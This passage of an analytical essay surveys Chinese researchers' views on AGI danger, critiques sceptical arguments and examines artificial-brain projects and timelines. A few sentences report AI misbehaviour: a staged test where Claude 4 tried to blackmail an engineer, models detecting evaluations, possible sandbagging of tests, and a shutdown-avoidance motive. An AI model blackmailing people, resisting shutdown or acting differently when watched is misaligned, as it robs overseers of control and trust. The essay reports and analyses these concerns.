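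The demand for delays would be especially awkward for Chinese companies, several of which publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run or modify a model. The signatories point out that publishing weights is irreversible, so delays are particularly important for open models. They recommend that developers remove dangerous biological information from training data, though they say this would only slow the spread of such knowledge.

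A month later, researchers from several countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for safety research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names Pan Xudong of Fudan University, Du Yuejin of Zhejiang University and Xiao Yajun of Huawei among the participants. Like Zhou Bowen, the organisers wanted governments and companies to invest enough in safety research for it to keep pace with AI capabilities.

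## Why do other Chinese researchers think the danger is remote or misdescribed?

Several Chinese researchers have called fears about artificial general intelligence ill-informed or premature, and others think people are worried about the wrong danger. Most of their statements predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Progress since then has greatly weakened some of their arguments but barely affected others.

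### The alarm comes from outsiders

Foreign celebrities did much to spread fear of AI among the general public in China. In June 2014 the British physicist Stephen Hawking said on American television that AI could become a real danger in the not too distant future. About a week later, Science and Technology Daily (2014) reported the remark as a prophecy from the "king of the universe" in *机器人“进化”卡在哪？* ("Where is robot 'evolution' stuck?").

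Early the next year, a long blog post on superintelligence by Tim Urban spread in translation through the messaging app WeChat. The post relied on Ray Kurzweil, an American futurist who expects people to merge with machines in 2045, an event he calls the singularity. William Wang (2015), a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, tried to calm readers in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. In *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), he saw absolutely no need for people to worry about their safety.

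Much of Wang's essay is about Kurzweil. Wang searched the archive of the main international association for AI research and found no papers by Kurzweil or about the singularity. He added that Kurzweil took 250 pills a day to live until 2045 and sold longevity products to his followers. These are reasons not to take Kurzweil's claims on trust, but they are irrelevant to whether machines could become dangerous.

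Wang objected more convincingly that the theory has no mathematical statement, testable measure or repeatable experiment behind it. He traced the idea to Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023 without a superhuman machine, so Wang was right to distrust the dates.

Song-Chun Zhu, then still a professor in Los Angeles, made a similar complaint in an essay in late 2017. He objected that a physicist who had worked on black holes in the 1970s and had never studied AI kept being brought out to predict the end of humanity. He gave no name, but the description fits Hawking. Zhu also described a radio programme which claimed that two computers at Facebook had invented a private language and that a terrified programmer had saved humanity by pulling the plug. He compared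 such reporting to a children's whispering game in which the message gets more distorted at each step and ends up frightening the people who started it.

His best evidence that inside knowledge matters came from a robot contest he attended near Los Angeles in 2015, where anyone who saw only the performance would have badly overestimated the technology. The robots drove a car, opened doors and climbed stairs, and at first they impressed him too. Then he found out that students were directing nearly every movement by remote control. A robot would miss a door handle by a centimetre, or lose its balance on the stairs before its operator could react.

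An engineer who knows what today's machines cannot do still has to guess what later ones will do, and Zhu's own essay gives a reason to doubt that most specialists guess well. He wrote that AI has split into separate disciplines since the 1980s, and that most professors work in only one of them, often on a single problem. Most of the older researchers who could see the whole field have retired or died. If he is right, an expert on face recognition is partly an outsider on general intelligence too.

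Experts already disagreed about the danger in 2015. For *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will intelligent robots surpass humans?"), an article in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, Liu Liyuan (2015) interviewed people on both sides. The most alarmed was Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things humanity is doing. The sceptics were Jay Lee, who ran a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, and Chen Zifu, a doctoral student in the history of science with a background in computing. None of the three was a leading AI researcher.

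The facts no longer support the objection. Andrew Yao, whom MIRI quotes, and the three scientists in Logogram's essay are clearly insiders. The objection is still fair when applied to a particular celebrity or blog post.

Zhu himself never thought general intelligence was out of reach. In the 2017 essay he argued that the crow, which solves new problems with a tiny brain and very little data, proves that a solution exists. He now runs an institute devoted to finding one. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, reports that he still wanted China to avoid copying the American focus on large language models. The headline describes the race for general AI as a struggle to control the narrative. Zhu seems as concerned as ever about who controls the public account of AI, but the rival is now the United States.

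### General AI has barely begun

In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Tan (2018) said in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* that general AI was "still in its starting phase". He said machines had beaten people at single tasks such as Go and face recognition but were very weak at abstraction and reasoning. He contrasted them with the human brain, an all-purpose system that can learn from one case and apply the lesson to others.

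He then listed several beliefs about AI that he considered mistaken. One was that AI had reached the level of a five-year-old child and was about to surpass people completely. Another was that robots would rule the world and enslave humans within thirty years. He also criticised people who expected general intelligence to arrive very quickly.

Tan worried mainly that AI would fail to meet expectations. He told the legislators that several earlier slumps in AI research had followed unrealistic goals. After the computer program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, he said, local governments, companies and investors had "swarmed like bees" into the industry, and some organisations were exaggerating AI's abilities for their own gain. He wanted to prevent a bubble, and he attributed predictions of robot rule and of instant riches to the same ignorance.

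Tan called the move from specialised to general AI an "inevitable trend" and human-level intelligence in machines the field's "grand ultimate goal". His list of possible social problems includes a loss of control over security, though he did not explain whether he meant control over the machines themselves. He rejected a particular deadline and a particular story about slavery, but left open whether people could control general AI once they had it. Zeng Yi thinks finding a way to do so may take decades, which would be a reason to start looking while general AI is still at an early stage.

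By 2022 Tan sounded more sceptical. *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao, 2022) reports that Tan told a forum that a general AI able to reproduce human intelligence as a whole was "neither possible nor necessary", and that researchers should not make it a major goal. This is hard to reconcile with his view four years earlier that general AI was an inevitable trend. A stricter definition may explain part of the change, since he still approved of using one system for many tasks and ruled out only a complete artificial counterpart to the human mind.

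*人工智能的五大派* ("The five schools of AI"), a 2015 column in Science & Technology Review, had already observed that many disputes about AI arose because people meant different things by the term. Some experts thought AI had already arrived and would simply improve, while others thought real AI had yet to appear and would change everything when it did.

AI progress has weakened the argument about timing more than any other in this debate. In 2015 Wang could point out that speech recognition failed with children, old people and strong accents, and that translation from Chinese into English was poor. He included a picture in which the English "translation" was a translation server's error message. When he considered whether robots would surpass human intelligence within ten years, he predicted more mistakes like that one. He also said that deep learning, the technique behind today's language models,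 had made no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics.

A single language model can now translate, write programs and reason through a mathematical problem, which removes much of the contrast Tan drew between specialised machines and an all-purpose brain. The contrast still holds for robots and for learning from very few examples, which people do better. Nobody can yet test the claim that robots will rule by 2048, thirty years after his lecture. But researchers who were calm because of the state of the art in 2018 would now need a different argument.

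In 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie, a group of scientists and humanities scholars met to discuss AI. According to Wenhui Bao (2017), in *人工智能* ("Artificial intelligence"), Wei Hui, one of the scientists, said that people had seriously underestimated the complexity of human intelligence and would discover the difficulty only when they tried to simulate it.

He may well be right about the difficulty, but a machine need not simulate human intelligence to exceed it. According to Zhao's record of the 2022 forum, Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning specialist at Nanjing University, used the standard comparison to explain why AI researchers don't need to copy the brain: birds inspired aircraft, but aircraft don't fly the way birds do. The comparison also implies that the brain's complexity is a poor guide to how long other methods will take.

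### Machines only do what people tell them

Jay Lee told Liu Liyuan in 2015 that AI can learn only within its program, because software does not think for itself and a person has to write it. Lin Huimin, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who does not specialise in AI, made a similar argument in 2022 while chairing the forum that Zhao recorded. He said that computers can only do what humans instruct them to do, and credited AlphaGo's victories to the creativity of the people who wrote it.

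Lin also argued that only people can write programs, citing a mathematical result that no computer can automatically generate a program for arbitrary requirements. But the result rules out only a method that works for every requirement, which human programmers don't have either. Language models now write working programs from ordinary descriptions. This also weakens Lin's further claim that computers cannot extend their own capabilities, because AI is made of software, and a system that writes software can help build its successor.

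Lin was more careful about AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned Go by playing against itself. He pointed out that this works because anyone can settle who has won by counting the 361 points on the board, and that few problems have results so easy to check. Developers have since applied similar training to mathematics and programming, where a program can also check the answer, so the method now covers much more than board games. But Lin was right about the limitation, because the method is still harder to use where a program can't judge which answer is best.

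Another member of the forum, the neuroscientist Gu Yong, noted that AlphaGo Zero had found moves no human had ever thought of. Its programmers had set winning as its goal and left it to find out how, so it followed their instructions fully even when it played moves they could not have specified.

Jiang Xiaoyuan had illustrated the difficulty seven years earlier with a chess program he owned, which learned from experts' games on the internet. As it improved, he came to win less than 20 percent of his games against it. Then he discovered an old line of play from the Ming dynasty that the online databases lacked, and he began winning 70 percent. He told Liu Liyuan that a programmer could fix this by adding a rule that the program should learn from its opponent after repeated defeats. He would be frightened if a program came up with that rule by itself. He admitted that there was little evidence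 of this happening, but thought people might not notice it until too late.

In 2015 Jiang joked, with a serious point, that rebellious machines would agree never to pass the Turing test, so as not to alarm anyone. The international safety report of 2026 found that models can now sometimes tell when they are being tested. That is far short of failing a test on purpose, but a machine would have to recognise a test before it could do that.

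The argument that AI simply obeys people came up again in April 2023, after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* asked several academics for their views. According to an English-language summary that does not name them, they said GPT-4 just does what people tell it to do. They considered self-awareness the crucial threshold and thought GPT-4 was nowhere near it. One compared human intelligence to the speed of light, as a limit no computer can pass.

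The comparison is weak, because a well-tested physical theory explains why nothing can travel faster than light, and no theory of intelligence sets a similar limit at the human level. Jiang had already answered the related claim that an imitation cannot surpass its original. He told Liu Liyuan that there is no such theorem and that clever children surpass their parents all the time. Machines also play Go better than any person. Someone who believes in a limit would have to explain why it applies to intelligence in general but not to several particular skills.

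The academics' claim that GPT-4 only follows instructions was closer to the truth when they made it, because GPT-4 mostly answered questions. Developers now give models long tasks and let them choose the steps, so that description is no longer adequate. In one test, although an artificial one, Claude 4 tried to blackmail an engineer without being asked to.

The speakers do not all mean the same thing by self-awareness. In SELF格致论道 (2018), a Chinese series of public science talks, Liu Feng, who studied the resemblance between the internet and the brain, was asked whether the whole internet might become conscious. He said that connecting enough nodes does not produce consciousness, and that European scientists had linked many simulated neurons without producing it. He considered some of the fears groundless because science had no route to a conscious machine.

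Liu Feng was probably right that nobody knew how to build a conscious machine, and expert opinion has not changed much. In *人工意识* ("Artificial consciousness"), Lin Zuoquan (2025), a professor at Peking University, writes that the public generally thinks chatbots are conscious while experts generally think they are not. Lin calls consciousness an unsolved philosophical riddle and leaves open whether machines could have a different form of it. But the argument also depends on the premise that only a conscious machine could threaten people, which the speakers do not defend. The 2021 paper on AGI also relies on this premise without defending it.

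Engineers can already build a more practical kind of self-awareness, one that does not imply the machine feels anything. At the forum Zhao recorded, Gu described a robotic arm that moved at random until it had learned a model of its own body. It could then pick up balls and drop them in a cup without feedback, and when researchers altered the arm, it learned a new model. Gu compared this to a baby discovering its limbs.

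Fu Xiaolan, a psychologist at the same forum, offered a better version of the objection. She said that people and animals need intelligence to stay alive, while computers have no such desire and simply follow instructions. But evolution is not the only possible source of a motive to survive. A machine with a task has a reason to keep running, because it cannot finish the task if it is switched off. It is still uncertain whether present models act on that reason outside staged tests, so Fu's point retains some force.

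### Researchers should build tools and leave strong AI alone

Zhou Zhihua accepts more of the danger than the other sceptics do. When the forum discussed machines with consciousness and emotions, he said that computer scientists want to make intelligent tools that obey and help people. According to Zhao's record, he saw no need to create self-conscious organisms that "may disobey or even take the place of human beings". He thought the risk would be real if somebody built one, but that most researchers do not intend to. He also thought the public was frightened partly because scientists had not explained this clearly enough.

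Tan agreed with him, and added that specialised programs are sufficient and more convenient. Fu disagreed, because she thought that machines meant to live and cooperate with people as counterparts would have to recognise human emotions and have some self-consciousness. Zhou answered that programs can display emotion without having it. That may satisfy customers, but companies may still try to build machines that have emotions.

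His argument depends on what most researchers want, but a few researchers with other aims could be enough to create the danger he describes. Tan pointed out in 2018 that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, was aiming at general AI, and that Microsoft had set up a laboratory for it with more than a hundred scientists. In China, Zhu's institute is now also working towards it. Researchers can also move towards general AI without intending to, because each improvement that makes a tool more useful tends to make it more general and more independent.

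Progress since 2022 has therefore weakened Zhou's reassurance but not his advice. If self-directed machines might replace people and nobody needs them, there is a good case for not building them. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence rests on a similar judgement, though its organisers wanted a ban, while Zhou was describing what his colleagues intended. Zhou and Tan both spoke before ChatGPT was released, so it would be unfair to count either man as a sceptic today based on those remarks.

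### AI is an ordinary technology that rules can manage

Tan argued in 2022 that whether AI is used for good or evil depends on the user's character. He said other technologies had brought similar problems. According to Zhao, Tan thought the most important response was to pass the necessary laws and regulations in time. He considered deepfakes and other machine-made content among the most urgent problems, saying they could threaten public and national security. He also mentioned privacy, jobs and unequal access to the technology.

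Tan judged near-term harms well. Convincing fake text, voices and video did become a widespread problem, and rules about labelling and misuse can reduce it. At the same forum, Gu worried that chatbots would pick up violent or racist language from their training data, and Zhou replied that developers could not find enough people to screen so much text in advance. These are familiar engineering and management problems that people can work on without a theory of superintelligence.

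Liu Zhuojun, a mathematician at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had helped companies write AI standards, said people must not authorise algorithms to make fundamental decisions, such as whether to launch a missile. Zeng Yi wants a similar rule for nuclear weapons, although he fears human extinction and Liu spoke only of keeping AI controllable.

*“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How strong AI will change the world", 2016), an essay on the ethics of AI, described AlphaGo as a tool that learns only in a metaphorical sense. It likened losing control of such a machine to losing control of an aircraft, a high-speed train, a dam or a nuclear plant. It gave more weight to the risk that a few people might control the technology and use it to damage the freedom and dignity of everyone else.

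Nuclear plants are an odd example for reassuring the public, since an accident can make a whole region uninhabitable. Still, the essay's comparison held up well for AlphaGo, which did nothing except play Go. Neither a dam nor a Go program changes its behaviour when an inspector arrives. Rules for ordinary technologies rely on this, because an inspector who measures a dam can expect it to behave the same way the next day.

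Testing the finished product would no longer be enough if a model could recognise that it was being inspected, a problem Liu and colleagues raised for AGI in 2021. Rules could still help, but they would have to include restrictions on what developers may build. Gao Wen recently proposed one such restriction, on systems that can rewrite their own goals.

Tan's condition that laws must come "in time" is the hardest to meet. Legislators can regulate deepfakes after the first scandals and still prevent most of the harm. But to prevent an accident with a machine that people could no longer correct, legislators would have to act before one had ever happened, relying on scientists who disagree about whether it can.

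## Can an artificial brain be built, and when do Chinese researchers expect one?

No known law of nature rules out an artificial brain. Huang Tiejun, who has made the fullest case in China for building one, has given dates for its arrival ranging from about 2039 to 2045. He wants engineers to copy the brain first and understand it afterwards, while other Chinese researchers in the field think the understanding has to come first. Hardware is already much closer to the scale of a human brain than brain maps are, and engineers would need maps at that scale to copy one.

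### De Garis and the China-Brain Project

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher, led one of the earliest attempts in China to build an artificial brain. He worked at Wuhan University and then at Xiamen University. He had earlier worked on a similar machine in Kyoto, and in *ATR's Artificial Brain Project* he gave its original aim as a billion artificial neurons. His opinions are poor evidence of what Chinese scientists believe. In *The Artilect War*, a paper he wrote at Xiamen, he called China "still a brutal one party dictatorship", which a Chinese colleague could hardly have published.

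The China-Brain Project began in 2008 with a four-year grant of 3 million yuan and a plan for 15,000 small neural networks, or modules. *The China-Brain Project*, a report by De Garis, Zhou and colleagues on the first six months, describes a larger plan, with a budget of 10.5 million yuan and 10,000 to 50,000 modules.

The method resembles selective breeding. For each task, such as recognising one person's face, a computer creates a population of networks, tests them and keeps the best. It changes the strengths of their connections at random, adds some connections, cuts others and tests again. When a network does its job well enough, it becomes a module, and designers called "brain architects" decide which other modules receive its output. Software stores these links in a table and runs each module in turn, 25 times a second, so that together they can control a walking robot. De Garis compared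 this to the "society of mind" of the American AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which many unintelligent agents together form an intelligent whole.

By October 2008 the team had some working detectors. They had photographed six people from five angles each and evolved a module to recognise one of them, using three pictures of that person and three of each of two others. The module also recognised the pictures of that person that had not been used to evolve it. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95 percent of the time. The team decided to use the manufacturer's software for the robot's 25 motors instead of evolving modules for them. They had not yet written the program to link the modules, and the group responsible for giving the robot self-awareness was still considering what to do.

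Even if the project had fully succeeded, it would not have copied a brain. When testing its software, the team assumed that each module had about 1,000 connections, so 50,000 modules would have about 50 million. A human brain has at least 100 trillion, two million times as many. The stated goal was a robot that made a casual observer feel it "has a brain behind it". That impression would prove little, since remote-controlled robots briefly impressed Song-Chun Zhu in 2015.

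Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher on the team, spent four weeks in China in 2009, partly to check de Garis's stories about the country's potential. In *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009), he reported that the answer to almost any nontrivial question there was some complicated form of "maybe". *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011), from the last year of the grant, still described a brain to be built, and no account of a finished one seems to have followed. The project may have left an institution behind, since Fujian province funded it as a "key laboratory" and a provincial key laboratory for brain-like systems has operated in Xiamen since 2009.

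### A war over artilects

De Garis is better known for predicting that artificial brains would cause a war. He began with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip tends to double every year or two. He extended the trend until a single atom stored one bit, which he expected by about 2020. A hand-held machine of this kind could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second. He estimated that the human brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) each, signalling up to ten times a second. The machine would be a trillion trillion times faster than the brain.

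De Garis called such machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and expected people to split over whether to build them. "Cosmists" would see artilects as the next step in evolution, while "Terrans" would fear that artilects might exterminate humanity as a pest. "Cyborgs" would try to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. The Terrans would have to attack before the artilects existed, because they would lose a war against them. The Cosmists would know this and arm themselves. De Garis expected the conflict to kill billions of people late in this century.

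De Garis's numbers are the least convincing part of his argument. Engineers did not reach one bit per atom in a hand-held device by 2020, and by then Huang Tiejun was citing the expected end of Moore's law as a reason to redesign computers. De Garis also admitted that supercomputers were close to his figure for the brain's speed yet far from intelligent, so speed alone cannot produce an artilect. He got his death toll by extrapolating from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars.

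His reasoning about a first strike deserves more attention, because it depends only on each side expecting the other to act. But he says little about agreements that would let the Terrans stop artilects without killing anyone. He told Vice that people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart. If that alarm grew gradually, it would also leave time to negotiate.

In the same interview he accepted that artilects might wipe out humanity by accident, for example by removing oxygen because it damaged their circuits. He compared this to a person killing bacteria by walking over a carpet. Zeng Yi later made a similar comparison with ants. He was building artificial brains anyway because he thought it would be tragic for humanity to stay at its "puny present level".

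### Huang's plan: copy, train, then understand

Huang Tiejun proposes something much closer to a real copy. In his 2015 article on the "superbrain", he allowed for either a physical copy or a simulation. He thought machines would then overtake people. The reasons Logogram lists are that electronic devices outperform living tissue and can run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves, and that machines would keep accumulating data to learn from.

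*Brain-like Machine* (Huang, Yu and Liu, 2019) sets out the engineering in detail. By then Huang had come to see software simulation on ordinary computers as a stopgap. Ordinary computers store and process information separately, whereas a brain does both in the same network. The artificial neurons in current AI also derive from a simplified 1943 model that treats a nerve cell as an on-off switch.

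Huang and his co-authors propose reproducing the brain's structure first, then training the machine until it functions like a brain, and studying how it works last. They say the common assumption that engineers must understand intelligence before they can make it gets the order backwards, because it makes one problem depend on solving a harder one. Their precedent is deep learning, which succeeded before anyone could explain why.

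Engineers first need a map of what each type of neuron and synapse does and how they all connect. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and around 100 trillion connections, but the authors stress that it is a physical object of limited complexity. They see no technical barrier that scientists cannot overcome. Biologists have had equations for the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, called a spike, since 1952. In 1998 Bi Guoqiang and Mu-ming Poo described how a synapse from one neuron to another strengthens when the first repeatedly fires just before the second, and weakens when the order is reversed.

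Next come devices that imitate these parts. In the simplest common model, a neuron stores charge like a leaky bucket. Its voltage u follows the equation

τ · du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R · I

where u₀ is the resting voltage, I the incoming current, R the cell's electrical resistance and τ a constant that sets how fast the charge leaks away. Once u passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage drops back. A chip can reproduce this behaviour in its circuits without calculating it. Neurogrid, a circuit board from Stanford University, uses 340 transistors for each neuron and runs a million neurons on five watts.

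The connections are harder to build than the neurons, because each neuron sends its spikes to thousands of others and ordinary supercomputers are poor at delivering huge numbers of tiny messages. In SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester that Huang and his co-authors examine closely, a message carries only the address of the neuron that sent it, not a list of destinations. Each router looks up that address in a table and copies the message in the directions listed there.

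Huang and his co-authors say far less about training an artificial brain than about building its hardware. They cite Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that engineers build a machine like a child's brain and educate it. They expect the finished machine to be much faster than a person. Peking University's artificial retina already fires 40,000 times a second, about a thousand times faster than the eye, and a system at Heidelberg University runs 10,000 times faster than living neurons. At Heidelberg's speed, a twenty-year education would take under 18 hours, but only if the teachers and the world around the machine ran equally fast. A simulated world could do that, but engineers would have to build it too.

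The authors also ask whether such a machine could do things that no ordinary computer can. They point out that people can see that 1 equals the endless binary fraction 0.1111…, and claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot discover this. But people prove the equality in a few lines, without checking infinitely many digits, and a computer can carry out the same proof.

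Their other argument relies on a theorem by Wolfgang Maass, who proved that a spiking network can imitate any Turing machine. In his construction, a string of binary digits b₁, b₂, … becomes a delay between two rhythms:

φ = b₁ × 2^(−1−c) + b₂ × 2^(−2−c) + …

where the constant c keeps the delay shorter than one cycle. In principle, one delay can hold a string of any length, and one operation can change all of it. In practice, if a cycle lasted a second, reading the fiftieth digit would require timing finer than a millionth of a billionth of a second, while a spike lasts a thousandth of a second or more. Random noise in a physical device would erase the extra digits. Huang and his co-authors rightly leave the question open, and the case for an artificial brain does not depend on it.

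### The dates

Huang has made forecasts about several different milestones. In 2015 he said the world would know by 2025 whether machines can surpass people. He expected AGI itself to arrive in about 2045, on analogue hardware, which works with continuous signals. In 2019 he and his co-authors expected a detailed map of the human brain within twenty years. They expected a machine with a structure close to the brain's and far better performance in about the same period, or around 2039. In 2024 he said that in twenty years, or about 2044, AI would be able to do anything people can do, and much faster.

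Huang's 2019 forecast is about a particular kind of machine and his 2024 forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so their dates needn't match. But a machine that far outperformed the brain in 2039 would presumably also fulfil the 2024 forecast, so Huang either became slightly more cautious or was using "twenty years" loosely.

The 2025 prediction was about what people would know, and at the end of that year people still disagreed about whether machines could surpass humans in general. Progress in language models had made this much more plausible than in 2015. But these models ran on conventional digital chips and used the simplified neurons that Huang considered inadequate. Their progress therefore supports his belief that machines can become very capable, and weakens his reason for thinking they must resemble a brain to do so.

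A shorter-term forecast in the 2019 paper fared worse. The authors expected the Heidelberg group to finish a much larger machine by 2022, built from at least 500 silicon wafers and able to simulate a human brain in real time. They said 500 wafers would provide 500 million neurons, but at the 200,000 per wafer they report, the total would be 100 million. They hoped the machine's speed would make up the difference by letting each circuit do the work of many neurons in turn, which would require storing and reloading the state of all the waiting neurons. Some time after 2021, the president of Zhejiang University wrote in Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, that the world's largest brain-like computer had only on the order of 100 million neurons, about as many as a mouse has.

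### How large the gap is

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each has 5,000 synapses, a figure within the usual range, there are 430 trillion connections to copy. Recording them is the easy part. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so a list of every connection's destination would fill about two million gigabytes, which a data centre can store.

Running the network is harder. The SpiNNaker machine that came into service in 2018 has just over a million processor cores, each able to simulate between 1,000 and 10,000 very simple neurons, so in theory it could simulate between 1 and 12 percent of the number in a human brain. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, announced in August 2025, has about two billion neurons and 100 billion synapses built into its chips. The human brain has about 43 times as many neurons and 4,300 times as many synapses. To match the brain's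 synapses by 2039, engineers would have to double the number roughly every fourteen months, which is fast but has happened before in computing.

The maps are much further behind. In 2016 an international workshop hoped for detailed maps of the fruit fly, zebrafish, mouse and marmoset brains within ten years. In 2024 an international team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The best comparable map for the mouse, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with roughly half a billion synapses. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly and about 860,000 times as many synapses as the piece of mouse cortex. By either measure, the largest map would have to double in size almost twenty times to cover a human brain. It would have to double about every nine months to meet Huang's date of 2039, or about once a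 year to meet 2045.

Imaging speed gives some reason for optimism. In 2019 researchers imaged a whole fly brain in three days. At the same rate per neuron, imaging a human brain would take one microscope about 5,000 years, but a thousand microscopes could do it in five. The calculation is rough because human neurons are larger, and someone would still have to trace every fibre through the images and correct the mistakes. It suggests that mapping a human brain depends on money and automation, and that 2045 is conceivable but 2039 very ambitious.

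### Can engineers copy what they do not understand?

A wiring map would not show everything the brain does. In *脑科学研究的三大发展方向* ("Three directions for brain research", 2019), Mu-ming Poo, whose work on synapses Huang relies on, said that scientists understand quite well how single nerve cells process information. But he said they know very little about the network structure of the whole brain, and have only a shallow understanding of thought, decisions and consciousness.

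Huang could accept all of this, because his plan needs the knowledge of single cells that Poo says exists and is meant to work without the rest. His plan conflicts more sharply with the view of Yu Shan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *从脑网络到人工智能* ("From brain networks to artificial intelligence", 2016), Yu described brain-inspired computing as building new processors based on a deep understanding of how the brain processes information. In *类脑智能与深度学习的几个问题与思考* ("Some questions and thoughts on brain-inspired intelligence and deep learning", 2019), Jiao Licheng, Yang Shuyuan and Han Junwei, three computer scientists in Xi'an, explicitly wrote that first-rate brain-inspired technology is impossible without first-rate computational neuroscience, which builds mathematical models of the brain.

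The best argument for understanding the brain first is that a builder has to decide what to leave out. Huang and his co-authors expect brain-like behaviour to appear once the simulation is accurate to "a certain range", but they do not say what range. Jiao and his colleagues point out that the brain contains chemicals called neuromodulators, which keep adjusting the behaviour of large networks to suit the situation. A copy that reproduced every connection but left these out might be useless, or it might work perfectly well. An engineer would need some of the understanding that Huang hopes to postpone in order to know which in advance.

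Engineers would face the same problem if they connected 86 billion artificial neurons and got only meaningless activity. The fault could lie in the map, the devices, the training or some process nobody had thought to include, and without a theory they would have little idea where to look.

Some evidence supports Huang's side. In 2009 a team in Switzerland built a detailed simulation of 10,000 neurons from the cortex of a young rat, and the model produced gamma oscillations, a rhythm found in living brains. Structure alone can therefore produce some brain-like behaviour. But a rhythm falls far short of thought, and a simulation of a whole brain would be much harder to compare with the original than one of a small circuit.

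Copying the brain and understanding it will probably advance together. Engineers could build part of an insect's brain, compare it with the living one, find out what they had missed and move on to a larger animal. This would weaken Huang's claim that understanding can come last, but not the useful part of his argument, that engineers can start building without a complete theory of intelligence.

### Would a copy be wiser than the original?

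Huang hopes that a superbrain will be less narrow-minded than people, which is surprising given that it would be a copy of the human brain. If people are narrow-minded because of how their brains are built, an accurate copy would be too. If the cause is upbringing, the outcome depends on training, which he says little about. His hope is most plausible if narrow-mindedness comes from hunger, fear of death and competition for mates, which a machine would not have unless someone built them in.

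The 2021 paper that Huang co-authored makes the problem harder by treating whole-brain emulation as the only way to reproduce human values in a machine. For both ideas to work, a copy would have to keep the values people want and lose the faults they dislike. Engineers might manage that by editing the copy, but they would have to understand which parts of the brain produce which traits.

### "With probability one"

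Guang-Bin Huang of Southeast University in Nanjing (not to be confused with Huang Tiejun) offers another way around the lack of understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence without Restriction Surpassing Human Intelligence with Probability One*, Guang-Bin Huang, Westover and colleagues (2024) claim to have shown that AI will eventually surpass people unless somebody restricts it. The team includes researchers at Tsinghua and in Singapore, Britain and the United States, so this is only partly a Chinese argument. *Neurocomputing*, a peer-reviewed journal, accepted the paper in November 2024.

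They argue that scientists will never work out exact equations for every type of neuron, and do not need to. Engineers could train a small artificial network to imitate each neuron and synapse, and then replace the brain's parts on paper one by one until they had an "AI twin" of the whole. The argument goes like this:

1. The output of every neuron and synapse is a piecewise continuous function of its input, which means that it varies smoothly except for a limited number of jumps.
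2. An artificial neural network can approximate any such function with an error as small as one likes.
3. Joining such functions together produces another function of the same kind.
4. An AI twin can therefore approximate the whole brain as closely as one likes.
5. AI also has better sensors, more computing power, improving algorithms and faster exchange of knowledge, and it grows exponentially.
6. Without restrictions, it will surpass human intelligence with probability one.

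The second step relies on a theorem that Kurt Hornik proved in 1991. It shows that a network with a single layer of hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The network adds up terms of the form β · g(a · x + b), where x is the input, g is a fixed curve, and a, b and β are numbers that training adjusts. The theorem establishes only that suitable numbers exist. It does not show how to find them, how many units the network needs or how to measure a living neuron well enough to imitate it.

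The proof of the third step also contains an error. The authors assume that if two inputs are close enough, their outputs will be close too. That is true of a continuous function but not at a jump, and their own account of the brain includes jumps, because a neuron either fires completely or not at all. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 1. If the true input is 1.001 and the twin's slightly inaccurate version is 0.999, the real neuron fires and the artificial one does not, so an input error of 0.002 produces the largest possible error in the output.

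Loops make this worse. If an error doubles each time a signal goes round a circuit, an error of one part in a million will be as large as the signal after twenty rounds. The authors make a similar objection to conventional models of neurons, warning that small inaccuracies at the lowest level could produce big differences higher up. They don't explain why their own approximations would avoid the same problem.

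These flaws may not matter much in practice. Living neurons are noisy, and a person whose neurons fired slightly differently this morning is still the same person. An artificial brain would only need to behave like a human brain in general, without matching one spike for spike. But that is a different claim from the theorem, and experiments would have to show whether brains tolerate errors well enough for it to be true.

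A more serious problem with the conclusion is that a perfect twin would only equal a human brain, so any superiority has to come from the fifth step. The advantages listed there are real, and a human-level machine that engineers could speed up and duplicate would probably outperform any person, but the paper asserts these advantages without proof. It also says that human intelligence is hard to define, which makes it difficult to prove that something has surpassed it.

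"With probability one" has a precise meaning in mathematics, and the authors would need a probability model to justify it. They don't give one. If AI had a 1 percent chance of surpassing people each year, the chance that it had done so would be 63 percent after a century and over 99 percent after five centuries, and would approach certainty. But if the yearly chance started at 1 percent and halved every year, the total would never reach 2 percent. Which model fits depends on whether progress continues. The authors assume that it does, and their phrase "without restriction" rules out most of what might stop it.

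Their title is therefore much stronger than their argument, which gives some support to the idea that an artificial brain is possible in principle. The argument leads them to warn of existential risk and suggest practical limits on computing power and the size of AI models, because regulators can count chips but have trouble seeing algorithms and data.

### What the state programmes are for

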